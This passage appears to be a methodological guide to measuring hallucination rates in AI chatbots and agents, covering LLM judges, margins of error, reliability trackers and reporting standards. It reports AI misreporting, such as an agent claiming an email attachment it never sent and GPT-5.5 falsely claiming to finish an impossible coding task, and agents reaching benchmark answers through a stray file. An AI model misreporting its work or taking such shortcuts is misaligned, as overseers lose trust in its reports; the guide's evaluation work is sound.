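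|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −1 | 0 |
| Also the agent's actions | 39% | 46 | 16 |
| Also the records returned | 7% | 81 | 68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 81 | 59 |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and couldn't tell them from the faulty ones. Seeing the returned records affected false alarms the most. Seeing the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at catching misreported values, possibly because the reasoning repeats the wrong value as though it were settled.

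Misreported values, the faults most like an ordinary hallucination, were the hardest to catch. Even when judges could see everything, each caught only 49 percent of them on average. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that had passed a run as safe, the judge's explanation included the contradiction between the reported value and the record, but the judge didn't treat it as a reason to fail the run. Stating in the prompt that any contradicted value is a failure could address this.

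Specialist training didn't guarantee a better judge either. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general version caught all nine. The sample is small, and each faulty run was a short task with one planted fault, so the rates may not hold for longer, messier work.

### Style, family and updates

LLM judges tend to favour polished answers, which is a particular danger in fact-checking. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers in NewsBench were also the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Straits Times. A tester can measure the bias by writing the same false claim in two versions, one plain and hesitant, the other confident with headings and citations, and comparing how often the judge catches the error in each.

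Judges may also grade models from their own family more leniently. In Ghafouri's study, judges' detection rate was 10 percentage points lower for faults in runs by agents from their own family, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the types of fault. A tester who suspects favouritism therefore has to compare detection rates on similar faults. Repeating the grading with a judge from another developer also helps, because it shows whether the ranking changes.

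Using a panel of judges helps less than one might expect, because the judges make many of the same mistakes. A majority vote of Ghafouri's six judges caught 35 percent of the misreported values, fewer than the average judge caught alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which covers rubric scoring rather than fact-checking, examined 84 of one judge's most confident errors. The median score of three other judges repeated the wrong answer in 82 of them.

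Finally, a developer may update the model behind a judge. As Fiedler points out, the tester can run the new judge on the existing labelled set without paying for new labels. A few changed verdicts don't prove that the judge has changed, since unchanged judges repeated their verdicts only 93 percent of the time in Ghafouri's study. If sensitivity or specificity has shifted, the tester should regrade the older systems' answers before comparing those systems with new ones.

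### Where people and a judge disagreed

The Singapore and Korean test used one LLM judge to grade agents built on three models. The 12 tasks, which included welcoming new employees and handling refunds, mainly tested whether agents leaked confidential data. Each institute ran every task ten times per model, and people checked a 10 percent sample of the runs.

The human labels matched the judge's on 99.3 percent of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6 percent in Korea's. Most criteria were easy to meet, but chance alone doesn't explain the agreement. In Korea's full set of runs, the judge marked about 81 percent of criteria as met, 14 percent as unmet and the rest as not applicable. If the human labels in Korea's sample had similar proportions, kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, would be about 0.86.

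The judge had the agents' tool calls, so it could catch false reports. One agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, and the judge failed the agent because the call that sent the email had no attachment.

Baek and colleagues report that the disagreements were mostly about interpretation. In one task, an agent had to summarise software issues without revealing the secrets in them. The agent read only the titles, and the judge gave it credit for safety because no secret appeared in the summary. The human grader marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent had never seen a secret it could leak. In another task, an agent extracted the wrong data but put it into the right structure, and the graders disagreed about whether the structure should still count. A more capable judge wouldn't settle either dispute without a clearer rule.

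Small disagreements matter more when a run must meet every criterion to pass. Singapore's 99.3 percent agreement on individual criteria corresponds to 91.7 percent agreement on whole runs, because each run has about 11 criteria. In Korea's sample, agreement varied from 98.5 percent for one model to 91.9 percent for another, so the judge's errors may not cancel out when models are compared.

Good agreement doesn't make the scores reproducible either. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model met every criterion in 58 percent of runs in Singapore's test environment but only 35 percent in Korea's. The institutes used the same criteria and judge model but built their tools and simulated users separately.

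### Who should check what

Programs should check whatever has an exact answer, such as whether a file was opened or a booking exists. LLM judges are more useful where meaning matters. Ghafouri compared a rule-based program with a majority of the six judges, and their strengths differed:

| Planted fault | Caught by the program | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
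| Report of an action that never happened | 100% | 90% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |

Together they caught 97 percent of the faults. But the program could not raise a false alarm in this study, because the correct runs had all passed its rules by design. In ordinary use, combining the two would add some false alarms.

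People should then check the claims that the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed. In the earlier example, they would check all 140 flagged claims and find 45 false ones. If they also checked 200 of the 860 passed claims and found one false, they would estimate about four false claims in all 860, for a total error rate of 4.9 percent. This takes 340 human labels and doesn't assume a sensitivity or specificity for the judge. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the passed claims, since one error in 200 is compatible with as many as 24 in the 860, which would make the total error rate about 7 percent. The tester needs a separate sample for each system, because the judge may miss more of one system's errors than another's.

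Experts' time is best spent on claims that ordinary graders can't settle and on those where a wrong label could hide serious harm, such as claims about drug doses. Forum AI sends its hardest cases to a panel of experts and to its own leadership. If the outside experts alone decided, the chatbots' makers would have less reason to suspect that the company's interests influenced the decision. Each ruling should go into the written rules, with the case that prompted it, so that graders can settle similar claims without an expert.

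## Reporting a rate and comparing it with others

Even with perfect grading, a tester knows the error rate only for the answers collected. Other questions, or the same questions asked on another day, would have given a somewhat different rate. The tester has to estimate the size of that difference before comparing two systems or promising users anything.

### The margin of error

For independent claims, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

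$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the measured error rate and *n* the number of claims. If 30 percent of 1,500 claims are false, the margin is 2.3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 27.7 and 32.3 percent.

Claims from the same conversation aren't independent, though. HalluHard takes up to 15 claims from each of 100 conversations per field, and one conversation about an obscure court case may produce ten false claims. With *m* claims per conversation, the margin grows by a factor of

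$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between claims within a conversation. It is 0 if knowing that one claim is false doesn't help predict whether the others are, and 1 if the claims in each conversation are either all true or all false. If *ρ* is 0.2, the factor is 1.95 and the margin is 4.5 points, the same as if the tester had checked only about 395 independent claims. On HalluHard's legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both with search, were 2.6 points apart, a gap too small to interpret with margins like these.

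The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but a tester can estimate the margin without one. One simple way is to draw 100 conversations at random from the 100 collected, allowing repeats, and recalculate the error rate. After the tester repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95 percent of the error rates gives the range. Spreading the same number of claims over more conversations narrows the margin. With 300 conversations of 5 claims each and the same correlation, it would be 3.1 points.

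The margin of error doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key or the grading. If a judge flags 14 percent of claims as false when only 5 percent are, grading a million claims will bring the margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, but the reported rate will still be about 14 percent.

### What zero errors shows

The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead calculate the highest true error rate at which finding no errors is still plausible. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in 75 independent questions is (1 − *p*)⁷⁵, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 3.9 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so showing that a system errs less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 questions without an error.

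AINGENS (2026), a company that sells writing software for medical professionals, announced that a test of its own product, MACg, found no hallucinations. The company uploaded five publications about clinical trials and asked 15 questions about each, and a pharmacist compared the 75 answers with the publications. The result is encouraging, but a system that hallucinates in one answer in 50 would have about a 22 percent chance of matching it.

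The limit is higher if errors cluster by publication, perhaps because the software misreads one badly formatted table. With a correlation of 0.2 again, the 75 questions give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 14 percent. The pharmacist was also the only reviewer, so nobody else would have noticed a missed error.

AINGENS acknowledges much of this. It describes the test as a pilot with one system and one rater, and plans a larger one with several reviewers. But it also concludes that workflow design is a major factor in whether a system hallucinates, which doesn't follow from a test of one workflow. The company would have to ask the same underlying model the same questions without its software, and the model might have made no errors there either.

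### Two systems, the same questions

A comparison is more precise when both systems answer the same questions and the tester compares them question by question. Suppose system A gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and system B gets 170 wrong, divided like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 770 | 30 |
| A wrong | 60 | 140 |

If the tester treats the two results as separate samples, the difference is 3 points with a margin of 3.4, so the systems could be equally good. But 140 of the errors are on questions that defeated both systems, and these say nothing about which is better. Only the 90 questions in the other two error cells do. Let *b* be the number that only A got wrong and *c* the number that only B got wrong. The margin for the difference is then

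$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or 1.9 points, and B's lead is unlikely to be chance. The tester collected no extra data to learn this, but readers can't repeat the calculation from the two error rates alone. They need the four counts.

In a test with a simulated user, only the opening question is the same for both systems. The tester can still subtract one system's error rate from the other's for each opening question, then measure how much those differences vary across questions.

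Long leaderboards also make some models look different by chance. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about eight pairs would still look different at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A buyer who picks two candidates before looking at the results avoids most of this problem.

### Answers that change

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 100 questions five times each and finds that 20 percent of the answers are wrong. The chatbot might fail the same 20 questions every time, or it might fail every question once. In the first case, a user who asks again gets the same wrong answer. In the second, asking again would usually expose the error, but the chatbot could be wrong on any topic. A test with one run per question would give an error rate of about 20 percent in both cases.

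In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for this kind of inconsistency on tasks that most people find easy. Their benchmark, built at Google, has 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. The models get no tools, so a failure comes from the model and not from a search engine or other software.

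The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When one success per family was enough, all five scored 100 percent. When they had to succeed every time, they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The gap between these two scores was much wider for weaker models, one of which fell from nearly 99 percent to 19 percent.

Some drop is inevitable, since a model with a 97 percent chance of success on each of four independent attempts would succeed on all four 88.5 percent of the time, close to the 85.8 percent average. The scatter of the failures is more informative. If the best models had failed the same 3 percent of families every time, both family scores would have been 97 percent. Because the failures were scattered, users can't simply learn which easy tasks to avoid, though taking extra care with images is a good start, since visual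 perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

There are only 136 families, so a single model's score has a simple margin of error of 4 to 7 points. The scores also don't show how models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong in four attempts and the failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong. This should keep the test hard, but scores from different editions won't be comparable.

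Agents have more ways to vary, because one different search can change everything that follows. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. Where possible, the Princeton team set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. The results still varied, because small differences in how servers schedule and round calculations can change a model's output.

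If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a consistent agent isn't necessarily a good one. In the current results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 17 percent of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15 agents. The most accurate completes 80 percent and scores 0.85. With five runs per task, a task that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails loses 0.64 or 0.96 of a point, so a score of 0.85 means that roughly 16 to 23 percent of that agent's tasks had mixed results.

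The tracker's overall reliability score combines three scores, for consistency, for how well agents cope with faults and rewording, and for how well their stated confidence predicts success. It has risen only a little over 24 months of new models. On GAIA, the agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents coped well with simulated technical faults but less well with reworded requests, which matters because customers phrase the same complaint in different ways.

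An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and reports 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but the ability to distinguish successes from failures hasn't improved much on GAIA and has worsened in some models.

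The Princeton team has had to correct its measurements. The first version of its consistency formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes out of five. Four outside readers were able to spot the mistake because the team had published the formula and the code. The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in their working folder and through copies online, and it closed both routes.

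The tracker measures whether agents complete tasks, not whether they tell the truth. A tester could use the same method to measure false reports by running each task five times and counting how often the final report contains a false claim. However, repeating questions is a poor way to make an average error rate more precise, because answers to the same question tend to be correlated. At an error rate of 20 percent, asking 1,000 questions once gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, while asking 200 questions five times gives 4.3 points if the correlation between repeats is 0.5. A tester with a fixed budget could ask most questions once and repeat a random subset.

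### Why one model has several published rates

A rate can change even when the developer, the model and the name of the measure stay the same. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then changed it to 2 percent about three hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, so Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said the new numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance", but Fortune found that it kept changing the hallucination rates afterwards. The changes may well have been correct, but readers can't judge them without knowing what was changed.

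Outside testers also revise their tests. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Models summarise documents they are given, without searching for more, and the rate is the share of summaries that contain unsupported material. Vectara later replaced the documents with a larger and harder set. The original leaderboard used HHEM, a model built to detect hallucinations, as its grader. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a second leaderboard that uses FaithJudge, an LLM judge that is given examples of hallucinations labelled by people. FaithJudge also grades question-answering and text written from data. "The Vectara rate" could therefore refer to any of several measurements, and a rise from one to another may only reflect harder documents.

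Google's FACTS suite avoids some of this confusion by reporting its parts separately. Besides the grounding test and the closed-book quiz, it includes a test in which models can search the web and another with questions about images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that the suite doesn't test rapidly changing information and that relying on Wikipedia for the quiz answers has limits. It also recommends looking at the suite's "hedging rate", since a model that hedges more may be more useful to journalists than one that always answers.

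Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, but it has results on several very different tests. The FACTS figures below are 100 minus the published scores. The HalluHard figures leave out coding, where the unit scored is a whole reply.

| Test | Task | Search | Denominator | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Answer from a supplied document | No, the document is supplied | All responses | LLM judges | 37.9% did not pass |
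| FACTS quiz | Recall facts found in Wikipedia | Off | All questions | Automatic, using reference answers | 69.4% not correct, including abstentions |
| SimpleQA, as run by Kalai and colleagues | Answer a short factual question | Default settings | All questions | Automatic, using reference answers | About 30% wrong |
| HalluHard | Give three replies with citations | Off | Sampled claims with citations | GPT-5-mini with web search | 71.5% failed |
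| HalluHard | Give three replies with citations | On | Sampled claims with citations | GPT-5-mini with web search | 30.6% failed |

The results range from 30 to 71.5 percent, and their average would be meaningless. Even the two results near 30 percent are barely comparable, because the HalluHard figure may include true claims with faulty citations. The same SimpleQA answers would also give a rate of 45 percent if calculated as a share of attempts, and 48 percent under the AA-Omniscience formula.

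The FACTS Grounding result looks worse than the SimpleQA one partly because FACTS Grounding fails a whole response for a single unsupported claim. Long answers can therefore fail often even when nearly all their claims are supported.

Rates reported for the same model sometimes measure different behaviours. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 85.5 percent on AA-Omniscience. When the testing organisation Apollo Research gave models a programming task that nobody could complete, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished it 29 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4. The first figure mostly reflects guessing about obscure facts, and the second reflects how the model reports its own work, so neither can be used in place of the other.

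### Whether the tests at least agree on the order

The tests differ in more than scale, because they rank the same models in different orders. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5 on HalluHard without search and gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA. GPT-5 gave more right answers on SimpleQA and did better on FACTS Grounding, where it was among the top four and Claude wasn't.

Results from 2026 conflict even more. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36 percent, compared with 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86 percent for GPT-5.5. The order was reversed on Forum AI's test of news questions that May, where 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained a false claim, compared with 25 percent of Gemini's and 41 percent of Claude's. The tests may not have used the same model versions, and Forum AI's judges have weaknesses. But a reversal this large probably comes mainly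 from the difference in tasks, since a model that guesses when it doesn't know an obscure fact can still report the news accurately.

Chance in the choice of questions is a less likely explanation. Artificial Analysis compared the Net Scores of 86 models on the public and private questions in the new version of AA-Omniscience. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Two sets of questions written to the same rules therefore rank models almost identically, at least when the models' scores are spread this widely. Models with similar scores near the top could still change order.

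Even within one test, a model's rank depends on the measure. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on that leaderboard, 4 percent, but isn't among the top three by Net Score. Third place has a Net Score of 46, so Argon must have answered at most about half of the questions correctly and abstained or given only partial answers on nearly all the rest.

A buyer should therefore start with the test closest to the intended use. For a tool that summarises contracts, that means a grounding test on long documents, and a model's place on a trivia leaderboard is weak evidence. If no published test comes close, testing the model on a few hundred questions from the actual work will probably be more useful than averaging rankings that disagree.

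### What a report should state

A reader who wants to repeat a test, or compare its rate with another, needs the following:

- The exact model version, its settings and instructions, the tools it could use, whether the tester used the app or an API, and the dates of the test.
- Who built the system, who paid for the test, and who could have stopped publication.
- Where the questions came from, which filters the tester applied, and when someone last checked the answers.
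- The rule for an error, including how graders treated partly right answers, hedged answers and claims for which they found no evidence.
- The counts behind every percentage. For short questions these are the right, partial and wrong answers and the abstentions. For long answers they are the supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims, plus the number of answers with at least one error.
- Who or what did the grading, with the judge's version and prompt, and its sensitivity and specificity on a labelled sample from each system.
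- The number of separate conversations, documents or question families, and a margin of error that allows for clustering.
- The number of runs per question, whether the rate is an average over all of them, and how many answers changed from correct to incorrect or back.
- For a comparison of two systems, the results for each question, or at least how many questions both got wrong and how many only one did.
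- Where the tester keeps the original answers and trajectories, and who may inspect them. If the questions are private, a random sample of them should be public.
- A version number and a dated list of corrections that gives each old figure next to the new one.
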